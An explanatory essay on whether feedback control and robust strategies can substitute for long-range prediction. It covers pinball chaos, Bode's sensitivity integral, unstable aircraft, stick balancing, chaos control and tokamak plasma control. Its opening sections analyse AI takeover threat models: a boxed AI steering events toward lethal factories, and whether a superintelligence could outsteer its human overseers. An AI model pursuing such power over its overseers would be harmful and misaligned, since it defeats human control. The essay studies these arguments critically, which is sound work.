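# Feedback control and robust strategies as substitutes for long-range prediction

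## The claim that steering can stand in for long-range prediction

Feedback control means reaching a goal by measuring the state of a system, adjusting it in response, and measuring again. A thermostat keeps a room warm this way without a weather forecast. A robust strategy is a course of action chosen because it turns out tolerably in many possible futures, so the planner has less need to know which one will arrive. Control engineers, economists, military thinkers and policy analysts have all developed theories of when such methods succeed.

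These methods now matter in a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some sceptics argue that even a superhuman intelligence could not foresee events far ahead, because much of the world is chaotic, so its intelligence would give it less power than people fear. Their opponents answer that power comes mostly from steering, which means reaching a goal by repeatedly observing, acting and correcting, without forecasting the whole path. How much steering can achieve without foresight is a question for companies and armies as much as for machines.

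### Twelve bounces

Both sides of the debate have used pinball as an example. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts, considers an idealised table with three disks at the corners of a triangle. The ball rolls without friction and bounces perfectly, and the aim is to keep it among the disks for as long as possible.

Two balls travel on parallel paths, a tiny distance *d* apart. They strike the first disk at slightly different points, where its surface faces in slightly different directions. For a disk of radius *R*, these directions differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*. Reflection doubles the difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R* to each other. When they reach the next disk, a distance *L* away, the gap between them is at least (2*L*/*R*) × *d*. With disks of radius 2 cm placed 5 cm apart, the gap grows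 at least fivefold at every bounce.

If two balls start 10⁻¹⁰ metres apart, about the width of an atom, the gap grows by a factor of 5¹² over twelve bounces, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball can hit a disk dead centre while the other misses it. Starting the ball more precisely would not help, because quantum mechanics makes its velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than twelve bounces.

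Chaos is the exponential growth of small differences in a system's starting state, which makes its detailed path unpredictable beyond some horizon. The prediction horizon is the time beyond which a forecast is no better than the long-run average. Better instruments extend this horizon very slowly. A player who can place a ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict its path for about four bounces, and a millionfold improvement in precision, down to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine more. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue more generally in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that when errors grow exponentially, the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

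The calculation describes a player who launches the ball and does nothing more. Control theorists call this an open-loop plan, a sequence of actions fixed in advance and carried out regardless of what happens along the way. Real players use flippers and follow a closed-loop policy, also called feedback, which is a rule for choosing each action from the latest observations. Heninger himself describes how professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to the flippers. The best can keep a game going until fatigue becomes the main limit. A catch removes any accumulated error, along with the effect of any disturbance, meaning an outside influence that pushes a system off its intended course, such as a knock to the table.

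Correcting often matters more than measuring precisely. Suppose a player could see the ball on Heninger's table to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it back onto its intended line after each bounce. The error would reach half a millimetre before the next nudge and never get larger, however long the game lasted. If the player nudged the ball only after every fourth bounce, the error would grow to more than six centimetres between nudges, and the player would lose control of the ball. The difference is the feedback lag, the time between an action and when the player can observe and respond to its effect.

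Heninger instead writes that a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that performs consistently well. He concludes that chaos limits skill and that players improve by avoiding the chaotic parts of the table. His critics accept his geometry but not this conclusion. Professionals would still catch the ball and aim for the ramp if the prediction limit were 120 bounces instead of twelve. The calculation limits how far ahead a player can rely on an open-loop plan, one that is not adjusted as the ball moves.

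### The sceptics' case

Heninger and Johnson use pinball to illustrate a broader limit on prediction. They are responding to Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could see the future as clearly as the past. Such an intellect, they answer, would need perfect measurements, which nobody has. Weather is the standard example. Simulations of the atmosphere do well for a few days, but about ten days ahead they are less accurate than the historical averages for the place and season. An unpredictable system can still have predictable statistics, as a climate does, but in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson allow that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaos that humans have missed, but they infer that intelligence brings diminishing returns in systems dominated by chaos.

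The idea predates their essay. Sotala (2017), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, traces it to Anderson in 2010 and Lawrence in 2016, who both cited the complexity of the environment as a limit on intelligence. The simplest version, in The Conversation's *Will AI take over?*, is that a growing intelligence would eventually be unable to improve its predictions and so could not become more intelligent. This conclusion follows only if intelligence consists entirely of prediction.

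Recent arguments for limits on prediction are more careful. Ganguly (2025) treats chaos and Gödel's incompleteness theorems as independent limits on any algorithmic agent, and derives from chaos a finite prediction horizon for every agent whose observations have finite precision. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025, revised May 2026) borrows an example from the physicist Michael Berry, in which the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe is enough to spoil a forecast of gas molecules after about fifty collisions. The same essay grants that a superintelligence could "find interventions robust across many possible futures", which is a large part of what those who favor steering over prediction want to establish. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in a working paper, summarized in The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, that AI cannot rescue central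 planning because planners could never collect enough data for accurate predictions.

The sceptics are right to object to one kind of story that people tell about superintelligence. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes stories in which a machine in a box says something that slightly alters your tone of voice with the next person you meet, which sets off a chain of events beyond human understanding that ends in factories that can kill everyone. Such a scheme is an open-loop plan through a long series of chaotic systems, and chaos makes it absurd. The case for steering does not depend on schemes of this kind.

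Barak and Edelman (2022) give the most developed version of the argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. In their account, a sophisticated model forecasts the near future much more accurately than a simple one. Further out, both get worse until they do no better than a rule of thumb, and beyond that point sophistication adds nothing. They believe that decisions follow the same pattern, so they expect AI to be far more valuable as an engineer, whose bridge or program others can test on its merits, than as a chief executive, whose strategy can be judged only over years.

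As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues had sorted by later occupation. Barak and Edelman count mayors, members of parliament and chief executives as the people with the longest horizons, in time or in the number of people involved.

| Occupation | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
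| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

They argue that if information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top tenth of a per cent, about three standard deviations above the mean. Leaders plainly do not score that high. But the table is weak support for a law about horizons. Chief executives' scores rise with the size of the firm, when they should fall if more people means a longer horizon and a longer horizon means less use for intelligence. The heads of the largest firms score within a twentieth of a standard deviation of lawyers and judges. AI Impacts suggests that the same figures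 would result if firms had to trade intelligence against something else they want in a chief executive, such as charisma. It also proposes a correction to the theory. Finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system is itself hard, so the best performance need not demand less skill at long horizons, though each further increment of intelligence adds less.

Barak and Edelman separately argue that the contest to worry about is between AI systems with long-term goals and humans assisted by short-term AI. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. On their view, steering works, and the human can do it too, by asking an adviser how a decision will improve revenue or market share, watching whether it does, and changing course. The AI chief executive would have an advantage only in strategies too intricate for anyone to check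 along the way, and those are the strategies that an unpredictable world spoils.

AI Impacts, which published Heninger's work, doubts that this is enough, because humans are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems. It thinks Barak and Edelman show that the gap between such humans and a superintelligence may be smaller than expected, but not that it is close to zero.

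### What the other side answers

Sotala replies that a limit on prediction is of little use unless we know how close people already are to it. He points to forecasting tournaments, in which the best amateur forecasters did better on questions 300 days out than the other participants did at 100 days. He also cites Tetlock and Gardner's observation that these forecasters showed no ability to foresee shocks such as the attacks of September 11, 2001, but once the attacks had happened, they could forecast whether the United States would threaten Afghanistan's rulers with military action and whether those rulers would comply. An agent that steers by responding to events mostly needs forecasts of this second kind, made after a shock has occurred.

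The sceptical argument also seems to rule out too much, because it applies equally to humans. If plans need predictions and chaos defeats predictions, then humans should not be able to achieve much by planning, yet they have built cities and flown to the moon. To save the argument, a sceptic must add that humans have already found nearly all the regularities there are, leaving only noise for a greater mind to work on. That is very hard to show, and it is hard to reconcile with the expectation that science will keep progressing. The objection seriously weakens Heninger's remark that a player who cannot predict cannot plan to perform consistently well. It is less effective against Barak and Edelman, who accept that human planning works and make a claim about the benefit of additional intelligence.

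The objection closest to engineering is that prediction and control are substitutes. The more firmly you can control an outcome, the less you need an accurate long-range forecast of it, a trade-off that the economists Millner and Heyen have modelled formally. Speed, forecast quality and force of intervention can also substitute for one another. A robot with a fast enough camera and hand can beat a person at rock-paper-scissors every time without any theory of the person's mind, because it sees the person's hand forming and responds before the throw is complete. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor is violently unstable, and simple controllers hold it in place by acting very quickly. A branch of physics studies how to control chaotic systems with small nudges, using the same sensitivity that ruins forecasts. A planner who can do nothing about a disturbance may still be able to limit the damage.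 Nobody can say where hurricanes will make landfall in twenty years, but a government can stop subsidising insurance for houses on exposed coasts, so that there is less to destroy wherever they hit.

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Its example of steering is the chess program Stockfish, which reaches checkmate whatever moves a human opponent makes. It adds that the two are entangled, since a good predictor has to plan and carry out experiments. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of the book, objects that a weather model able to run experiments would be more accurate than one that could not, but would still have no control over the weather. The objection is fair,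 since skill at prediction does not supply the means of control. But it also implies that tight limits on prediction need not tightly limit control, which depends on what the agent can change and how often. AI Impacts notes that people can influence the weather a little by seeding clouds, but that anyone trying to control it would have to adjust the inputs every day to keep up with the growing uncertainty.

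The need for constant attention is a weakness of steering. In the online discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one participant described chaotic systems as steerable, since a weak push in the right place can send them almost anywhere. Another replied that the pushing must continue, because a chaotic system soon stops doing what you wanted once you lose contact with it. If the system contains other agents who observe and correct more often than you do, they can cancel your influence with much less intelligence than you used to exert it.

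A more mathematical objection concerns growth. Chaos erases information about the starting state most thoroughly in systems that stay within bounds. In many such systems, including a pinball table and the atmosphere over a few weeks, every initial spread of possibilities eventually settles into the same fixed distribution, so the starting point no longer matters. Wealth and technology, however, have grown for centuries without settling down, and any physical limits are far off. A choice that speeds their growth can therefore have effects that chaos does not erase, which can make long-range planning worthwhile.

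A defender of Barak and Edelman can answer by splitting the future into a trend and the noise around it. A simple rule predicts the trend about as well as anything can, and elaborate rules tend to be more sensitive to noise, so over a long horizon the simple forecaster does as well as the brilliant one. The objector can reply that events unfold on many timescales at once, so a planner may set aims on the slow ones and work backwards to what must happen this week. Neither side has turned its position into a theorem. The defender's answer is also only about forecasting. Even if anyone can extrapolate the growth of an economy, it doesn't follow that everyone is equally able to get rich in it.

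### The reply as an argument

Taken together, these answers amount to an argument with three premises.

1. The correction claim: an agent can see and correct errors faster than they grow.
2. The robustness claim: plans exist which do acceptably in most of the futures that nobody can tell apart in advance.
3. The accumulation claim: an agent can gather resources, options and small advantages without knowing which future will come.

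Therefore the prediction horizon does not cap how distant a goal an agent can reach.

Pinball is a small example of all of this. The player uses the flippers to correct the ball's course. Catching the ball is a good move almost regardless of the path it took down. Points stay on the scoreboard after the ball is lost, and on some tables hitting a ramp often enough releases extra balls.

The conclusion is weaker than it may sound. Foresight can still be valuable, and an agent who steers may take longer or use more resources than one who could predict the whole course. Nor does the conclusion establish who would win a contest between agents who steer. Arguing from it to the power of a superintelligence requires a further premise, that greater intelligence makes for much better steering than rivals with ordinary intelligence and good tools can manage. Barak and Edelman's example of two firms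 gives reason to doubt that premise.

Steering cannot stand in for long-range prediction when errors become fatal before feedback can correct them, as when a pinball player can nudge the ball only at every fourth bounce. It also fails if the agent cannot see the error or cannot act strongly enough to fix it. AI Impacts allows that humans might be controllable even if they are unpredictable, provided the controller can feed a suitable signal into the system. Steering also fails when the agent cannot undo a decision, or can undo it only with a loss comparable to the stakes, just as a pinball player cannot recover a ball that drops straight between the flippers.

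A robust plan does acceptably over a wide set of possible futures or models, though it may be best in none, and such a plan may not exist. A thief with a single try at a six-digit lock faces a million futures that look alike, and no entry does acceptably in more than one of them. An opponent who sees the plan can deliberately create the same problem by picking the future in which it does worst. It can also be hard to say what counts as "most" futures. Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of futures or how actions lead to outcomes, so they may have no agreed way to say which set of futures is larger. The drifting statistics that Heninger and Johnson describe would leave a planner in this position.

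On accumulation, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* that groups of humans have repeatedly turned relatively small advantages in science, technology and planning into decisive ones. Some no doubt have, but supporting the claim would also require a count of the groups that had a small advantage and lost it. The long growth of the world economy does not provide that count, since it shows humanity accumulating as a whole and leaves open whether one party can outgrow the rest. The premise fails if different futures make different resources useful, so that an agent has to guess which to hold. It also fails if holding the resources uses up more than they provide, or if others can take them away. An agent that seeks power over its rivals gains no advantage if they accumulate just as fast.

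## What limits feedback: instability, delay and bandwidth

The correction claim compares how fast an error grows with how fast an agent can see it and act on it. Control engineers have theorems about this comparison, mostly for linear systems, in which doubling the input doubles the response. Few real systems are linear, but many are nearly linear while they stay near their intended course.

An unstable system, such as a broomstick balanced on a palm, moves away from its intended state unless something holds it there. A small tilt of the broomstick grows in proportion to e^(pt), where t is time and p is a number engineers call the unstable pole. A larger p means a faster fall. With p = 6 per second, the tilt doubles about every 0.12 seconds.

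### Bode's conservation law

Engineers treat a disturbance as a sum of waves, from slow drifts to fast jitter, and work out how feedback affects each one. At each frequency, the sensitivity function, S, is the size of the error with feedback divided by its size without feedback. An S of 0.1 means that feedback removes nine tenths of the error at that frequency, while an S of 2 means that feedback doubles it.

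Feedback can make things worse because it always arrives a little late. Let L be the response of the whole loop, so that a wave of size 1 comes back with size L after passing through the sensors, the controller and the machine. Then S = 1/(1 + L), and a strong response makes S small. But the loop also delays the wave, and at a frequency where the delay is half a cycle, the correction arrives when the error has reversed and adds to it. L is then negative, so 1 + L can be smaller than 1, which makes S greater than 1.

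Hendrik Bode, an American engineer who worked on feedback amplifiers, published a law in 1945 that relates the help to the harm. In its general form, which covers unstable systems, it is

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = π × (sum of the unstable poles),

where ω is frequency in radians per second (about 6.3 rad/s is one cycle per second). If a pole is a complex number, only its real part counts.

The logarithm is negative at frequencies where feedback helps and positive where it hurts. For a stable system the right-hand side is zero, so the help and harm balance. For an unstable system the harm must exceed the help, by an amount that grows with the instability. The controller affects the right-hand side only if it is itself unstable. The equation is therefore a conservation law, and a better design can move the harm to frequencies where it matters less but cannot reduce the total. Stein (2003), in a lecture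 first given in 1989 called *Respect the Unstable*, calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the control designer to a ditch digger, who must pile the dirt from each ditch somewhere else.

The dirt can't be spread over an infinite range of high frequencies in a layer too thin to notice. Stein argues that the loop would have to respond in a precisely known way at all those frequencies, and no physical loop does, because metal bends, valves lag, and computers take samples only so often. He uses the term "available bandwidth" for the highest frequency at which a loop still behaves as its designers intended. Practically all the digging and dumping has to happen below that frequency.

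Some loops are not bound by the exact balance. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, show that if a loop's response falls off slowly enough at high frequencies, feedback can reduce disturbances more than it amplifies them. The net reduction depends on how much faster the system is with feedback than without, so it still requires bandwidth. Muramatsu (2026), in *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer*, studies disturbances that nearly repeat, as they often do in machinery. His controller uses past cycles to cancel the next one and can do so without amplifying other disturbances. In effect it forecasts, since a repeating disturbance can be predicted from its past. His proof covers only machines that are already stable, and the amplification returns if the controller's bandwidth is lower than the frequencies it has to suppress.

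### The X-29 and the X-59

The X-29, an experimental American jet with forward-swept wings, flew from 1984 to 1992. Its designers wanted it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds, because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes downwards, which adds weight and counteracts some of the wings' lift. But lift acts further forward at subsonic speeds, which made the aircraft severely unstable, with an unstable pole of about 6 rad/s. Stein compares flying such an aircraft by hand to balancing a stick one foot long.

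Several teams used automated tools to design controllers for it, but none could meet the military's safety margins, and they argued for years about what the others were doing wrong. Stein later showed with a back-of-the-envelope calculation that none of them could have met the margins.

He assumed a favourable shape for the sensitivity function. S rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁, below which the pilot wants good control. It then stays flat at a peak value M up to the available bandwidth Ωₐ, and beyond that it equals 1. The area under the logarithm of this curve is Ωₐ ln M − Ω₁. Setting it equal to πp, as Bode's law requires, gives

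M = exp((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ).

For the X-29, p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40 rad/s, so M is about 1.73. Even a very good controller would amplify some disturbances by about 73 per cent. An aircraft twice as unstable would have a peak of about 2.77, while doubling the available bandwidth would reduce the X-29's peak to about 1.31.

The military required a phase margin of 45 degrees for the X-29, so its control loop had to tolerate a further lag of an eighth of a cycle before becoming unstable. The design that Stein derived from his ideal shape managed 35 degrees, and the aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the requirement. Stein suggests, as a rule of thumb, that available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole, but the X-29's was less than seven times.

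NASA returned to this calculation because it had a similar problem with the X-59, a supersonic aircraft with a quieter sonic boom. Grauer's 2025 paper, *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, checked Stein's reasoning against detailed models of the X-29. The conservation law held, with the integral agreeing to four decimal places across three versions of one control loop. Stein's 40 rad/s was also about right, but he wrongly attributed it to the bending of the airframe and the sampling rate of the flight computer. The first bending modes began at about 70 rad/s, and the computer was fast enough.

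The bottleneck was the hydraulic actuators that move the control surfaces, which begin to lag at about 20 rad/s. Together with the sensors and filters, they limited the available bandwidth to about 16 rad/s in the loop that Grauer examined most closely. A compensating network in the control law then raised it to about 40 rad/s. Grauer's results suggest that skilful design can increase available bandwidth, which Stein had described as a constraint that the hardware imposes before any design begins.

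The same remedy was not available for the X-59. That aircraft is at worst about half as unstable as the X-29, with a pole of 3.1 rad/s, but its structure starts to flex at about 33 rad/s. When Grauer put a bandwidth estimated from the hardware into Stein's formula, the predicted peaks were lower than those he found in 203 models of the aircraft at different speeds and altitudes. Yet when he calculated the aircraft's safety margins directly, they were acceptable. He concludes that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design. The formula's exponential dependence on instability is still worth keeping, because it means that a controller that works well on one system may fail badly on another that is only a few times more unstable.

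### When the controls reach their limits

Linear theory also assumes no limit on how hard or how quickly a controller can push. Suppose an error x grows at the rate px, and the strongest possible push reduces it at the rate U. Once x exceeds U/p, the error grows even against a full push, and no controller can bring it back. Every unstable system with limited controls has a threshold like this.

On 2 February 1989, a prototype of the Saab JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed while landing on one of its first test flights. The pilot escaped with minor injuries. The investigators had not yet published their final conclusions when Stein gave his lecture that December. According to press reports, the control hardware had worked properly, and the crash was caused by how the control laws behaved once the control surfaces were moving at their maximum speed.

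Stein simulated this kind of failure with a controller for the X-29. After small commands, the aircraft overshot by about 100 per cent and then settled. Larger commands drove the control surfaces to their speed limit, and a slightly larger command still sent the aircraft out of control. Surfaces at their speed limit fall behind the controller's commands, so the corrections are late and weak. Engineers redesigned the Gripen's control laws, but Stein points out that a controller designed for slower surfaces is also worse at rejecting disturbances. An agent that relies on feedback therefore needs spare control capacity and has to correct errors while they are small.

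### Delay and the balancing of sticks

Delay alone sets a simpler limit. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) derives it for a person balancing a stick on one hand. The derivation uses the complementary sensitivity function, T = L/(1 + L), which is the factor by which measurement errors pass through to the stick's movement. For any controller, the peak of T is at least e^(pτ), where τ is the delay between seeing and acting.

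In any stable loop, T must equal 1 at the unstable pole. The delay multiplies T by e^(−pτ) at that point, so the rest of T must equal e^(pτ) there. By a theorem of complex analysis, the rest of T must also be at least this large at some ordinary frequency. At ordinary frequencies the delay shifts a wave in time without shrinking it, so T itself is at least e^(pτ) at that frequency.

The e^(pτ) in the bound is also the factor by which an error grows during one delay. For a light stick, p is √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ℓ is the stick's effective length, about two thirds of its real length. Longer sticks fall more slowly, so they are easier to balance.

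| Effective length | Time for the tilt to double | Lowest possible peak of T, 0.2 s delay | Lowest possible peak of T, 0.3 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.22 s | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 25 cm | 0.11 s | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 10 cm | 0.07 s | 7.2 | 19.5 |

Leong and Doyle think a delay of 0.2 seconds is probably too short for a person and that 0.3 seconds is typical. The bound implies that when someone balances a 10 cm stick, tiny visual errors cause large swings. This doesn't strictly rule out balancing the stick, but a hand can move only so far and so fast.

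Where the person looks matters more than the length of the stick. When someone watches a point low on the stick, with a cap blocking their view of the rest, that point can appear still while the stick is moving. For a stick with an effective length of one metre and a delay of 0.2 seconds, watching a point half a metre up raises the lowest possible peak from 1.9 to about 11, which is worse than for the 10 cm stick.

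None of this depends on how the brain chooses its movements. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021) applies bounds of the same family to learned controllers that balance a stick using camera images. Predicting across the delay does not remove the limit either. Nagy, Milton and Insperger (2023), in *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track*, compare two models of how people balance a 90 cm stick, one that reacts to old information and one that first predicts what has happened since. A good predictor can work out how far the stick has fallen since the last observation, but it cannot account for a jolt that came after that observation.

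### How much a controller has to see

A controller that acts promptly can work with crude measurements. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum information it needs per step. Suppose an error grows by a factor of *a* at every step, and the controller receives one of *M* possible messages about it before acting. If the error is known to lie within some range, the message can narrow that range to 1/*M* of its width, and the next step stretches it by a factor of *a*. The uncertainty shrinks only if *M* is greater than *a*, so the controller needs more than log₂ *a* bits per step. If the system is unstable in several directions, the controller needs more bits than the sum of the logarithms for those directions.

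*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) gives the minimum number of distinct messages the controller needs per step when a system has one unstable direction. If the error grows by a factor of *a* each step without control, the minimum is the whole-number part of *a*, plus one. One bit per step is therefore enough for any system whose errors less than double. The result holds even with occasional very large disturbances. The controller normally narrows the range in which it expects the error, but occasionally checks whether the error has escaped that range. If it has, the controller searches exponentially wider ranges until it finds the error, then starts narrowing again. The scheme assumes that the controller can push hard enough to match any error, however large.

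On Heninger's pinball table, errors grow at least fivefold per bounce. A player who could nudge the ball at every bounce would therefore need at least 2.3 bits of information (log₂ 5) each time, or a choice of six messages if all messages have the same length. A forecaster needs the same amount per bounce, but needs it all at the start. Predicting twelve bounces takes about 28 bits about the ball's starting position, and predicting twenty-four would take 56, which is more than quantum mechanics allows. Steering the ball through a thousand bounces takes far more information in total, but the player has to distinguish at most six positions at each bounce.

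This calculation treats the ball as a linear system close to its intended path. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) states that in nonlinear systems, holding a system near a point and bringing it there from anywhere are fundamentally different problems. Practical schemes also tend to use data rates above the theoretical minimum. *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems under data-rate constraints* (2026), which allows for unknown disturbances, uses rates that are sufficient but higher than this minimum.

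### Small nudges in chaotic systems

In 1985 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that chaotic motion is uncontrollable as well as unpredictable. He thought the mathematician John von Neumann had been wrong to hope that small pushes in the right places could control unstable motion, because a small push would only turn one chaotic motion into another. In *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, Dubé and Després recount this history and credit Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke with showing in 1990 how von Neumann's idea could work.

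Their method relies on a chaotic system typically having infinitely many paths that would repeat forever if undisturbed. The operator observes the system each time it passes a chosen checkpoint, picks one of these repeating paths, and waits until the system comes close to it. The operator then adjusts a setting slightly so that the next pass lands back on the path or on a course that leads to it, and repeats this at every later pass.

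In a textbook model of an animal population, if this year's population is x, as a fraction of the maximum, next year's is rx(1 − x). With r = 3.9 the population fluctuates chaotically, but it would stay at 1 − 1/r, or about 0.744, if it ever reached that value exactly. Close to that value, each deviation grows 1.9-fold in a year and changes sign. An operator can cancel a deviation by raising r for one year by about ten times the deviation, so a deviation of 0.001 requires changing r by about a quarter of one per cent. If the operator can change r by at most one per cent, the population must first come within 0.004 of the target by chance, which can take on the order of a hundred years.

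Experimenters have made the method work on a vibrating magnetic ribbon, a diode circuit, a laser, a convection loop and an oscillating chemical reaction. According to *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015), they often reported slow convergence, a consequence of using small nudges. The nudges also have to depend on the state of the system. Pushes applied regardless of the state can sometimes turn chaos into regular motion, but *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth–Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015) notes that the operator then cannot choose which regular motion results. That paper uses Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's approach to keep a spacecraft near a point that forms an equilateral triangle with the Earth and the Moon.

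NASA had already exploited this kind of sensitivity to redirect ISEE-3 with small burns. It had stationed the spacecraft between the Earth and the Sun to study the solar wind. From 1982, controllers used the burns and five passes by the Moon to send it to the comet Giacobini–Zinner, which it reached in September 1985. But the mission is poor evidence for steering without foresight, because its planners had calculated the lunar passes in advance and used corrections to keep the spacecraft on that course.

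### Holding a plasma in place

Fusion research severely tests the correction claim. A tokamak holds a ring of hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Stretching the plasma vertically improves its performance, but any vertical displacement then grows exponentially. *Praxist* (2026) gives growth rates of 417 to 470 per second for a simulation of a machine like the British MAST-U, within the range that experimenters have measured on the real one. At these rates, the displacement doubles about every 1.5 milliseconds. The delay bound would exceed 10³⁶ for a person with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. It is about 1.25 for an automatic controller with a delay of half a millisecond, which is one control period in the simulation.

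In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a controller by trial and error in simulation and then used it on the real machine in China. In more than ten runs, it kept the plasma stable while it was operating, typically within 1 to 5 millimetres of the target. The machine's existing controller, which uses a simple formula and no model of the plasma, was about as accurate but drove the magnetic coils harder. Vertical instability is still far from solved on this machine. In an earlier series of 251 runs, 38 per cent ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and vertical displacement caused 77 per cent of those disruptions.

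Researchers on the American tokamak DIII-D have combined feedback with a short forecast. Their software, PACMAN, runs learned models and controllers together, and *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) reports nine experiments with it. *Sztuczna inteligencja przejęła kontrolę nad plazmą. Ludzkość może spać spokojnie* (Kowal, 2026) describes tests in which PACMAN made a decision every 20 milliseconds. In one test, it detected signs of a dangerous instability about 200 milliseconds in advance and adjusted the plasma in time to prevent it. A controller this slow could not catch a displacement that doubles every 1.5 milliseconds, but a warning ten decisions ahead gave it time to avoid a different kind of instability. The US Department of Energy's *AI Tackles Disruptive Tearing Instability in Fusion Plasma* describes an earlier experiment on the same machine that also aimed to prevent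 one type of instability from forming rather than suppress it afterwards.

### What speed can buy

Faster equipment makes the most difference where errors grow fastest. Halving the delay reduces the lowest possible peak, e^(pτ), to its square root. That would cut the peak from 7.2 to 2.7 for the 10 cm stick, but only from 1.9 to 1.4 for the one-metre stick. Doubling the available bandwidth also reduces the peak in Stein's formula to its square root.

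In *What's New is What's Old*, Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy study the spinning wheels that satellites use to point themselves. They raised the bandwidth of a wheel's controller from 0.5 to 1.5 times its normal value without changing the hardware. The controller then rejected slow disturbances better, but the peak of S rose from 1.34 to 3.29. If many of the disturbances have frequencies near that peak, the satellite points less accurately. They conclude that a satellite may point most accurately at a bandwidth well below the highest that the usual safety margins allow.

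The correction claim is therefore true of only some systems, and the ratio of delay to doubling time is a good first guide to which. The delay bound is 2 raised to the power of this ratio. If an error doubles every year and its overseers respond within two months, the bound is only 1.12. If they take three years, it is 8. An intelligent controller can improve its position by reacting sooner, by finding a better place to look, or by spotting trouble early enough to avoid it, as PACMAN did. But thinking faster cannot reverse an error that has outgrown the strongest available push.

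## How far ahead a planner who can revise needs to see

The plasma software PACMAN combines a short forecast with frequent correction. Engineers run robots, energy systems and data-centre cooling on the same principle, which they call model predictive control or receding-horizon planning. At each step the planner

1. forecasts the disturbances over the next few steps;
2. works out the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost over those steps;
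3. carries out only the first action in the sequence;
4. observes the result and begins again, with a forecast that now reaches one step further.

The planner discards the rest of the sequence after the first action, because the sequence is an open-loop plan made only to find a good first action. A robot that carries out several planned actions before observing again loses some of the benefit of feedback. The planner must also assign a value, called the terminal cost, to the state in which each sequence ends. A chess program does something similar when it searches several moves ahead and then scores the positions it has reached.

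A planner who can revise the plan can pursue a goal a thousand steps away with a forecast that covers five. We can calculate how much the planner loses by not seeing the other 995, at least in simple systems.

### What each further step of foresight is worth

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, answered it for linear systems with quadratic costs, in which an error twice as large costs four times as much. The simplest case has a single number to control. If the error is now x, the planner pushes by u and a disturbance w strikes, the next error is

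x′ = ax + u + w.

Each step adds a penalty of x² + ru². An uncorrected error grows by a factor of a, and r sets how heavily pushing is penalized relative to being off course.

Suppose the disturbances are independent and average zero, and the planner knows the next few exactly. The best push is then

u = −[P/(r + P)] × (ax + w₀ + Fw₁ + F²w₂ + …).

Here w₀ is the next disturbance, w₁ is the one after it, and the sum stops at the last disturbance the planner can foresee. P is the total future cost of starting with an error of 1 if no disturbances followed, and is the positive solution of P = 1 + a²rP/(r + P). The factor F = ar/(r + P) is the fraction of an error that remains after one step of the best control. F also determines how quickly a disturbance's effect on the current decision shrinks the further ahead it lies.

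With a = 1 and r = 1, F is 0.38, so a disturbance three steps beyond the next one gets 0.38³, or about a twentieth, of the next one's weight. With r = 100, F is 0.905 and the same disturbance gets about three quarters of the weight. When pushes are heavily penalized, it is better to spread the work over many small ones, so the planner has to start early.

The saving from each further step of forecast falls off faster than the weight on that step, because costs are quadratic. Forecasting the first k steps achieves a fraction 1 − F²ᵏ of the saving possible with perfect foresight. At r = 1, one step achieves 85 per cent of that saving and three steps achieve more than 99 per cent. At r = 100, one step achieves 18 per cent, and reaching 99 per cent takes about 23 steps.

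A planner who sees the state at every step needs less foresight when the system is unstable. With a = 2, F stays below 0.5 however large r becomes. This is because the effect of a push made now also doubles at every step, so offsetting a disturbance i steps further off takes a push only 1/2ⁱ as large, and the planner gains little by starting sooner.

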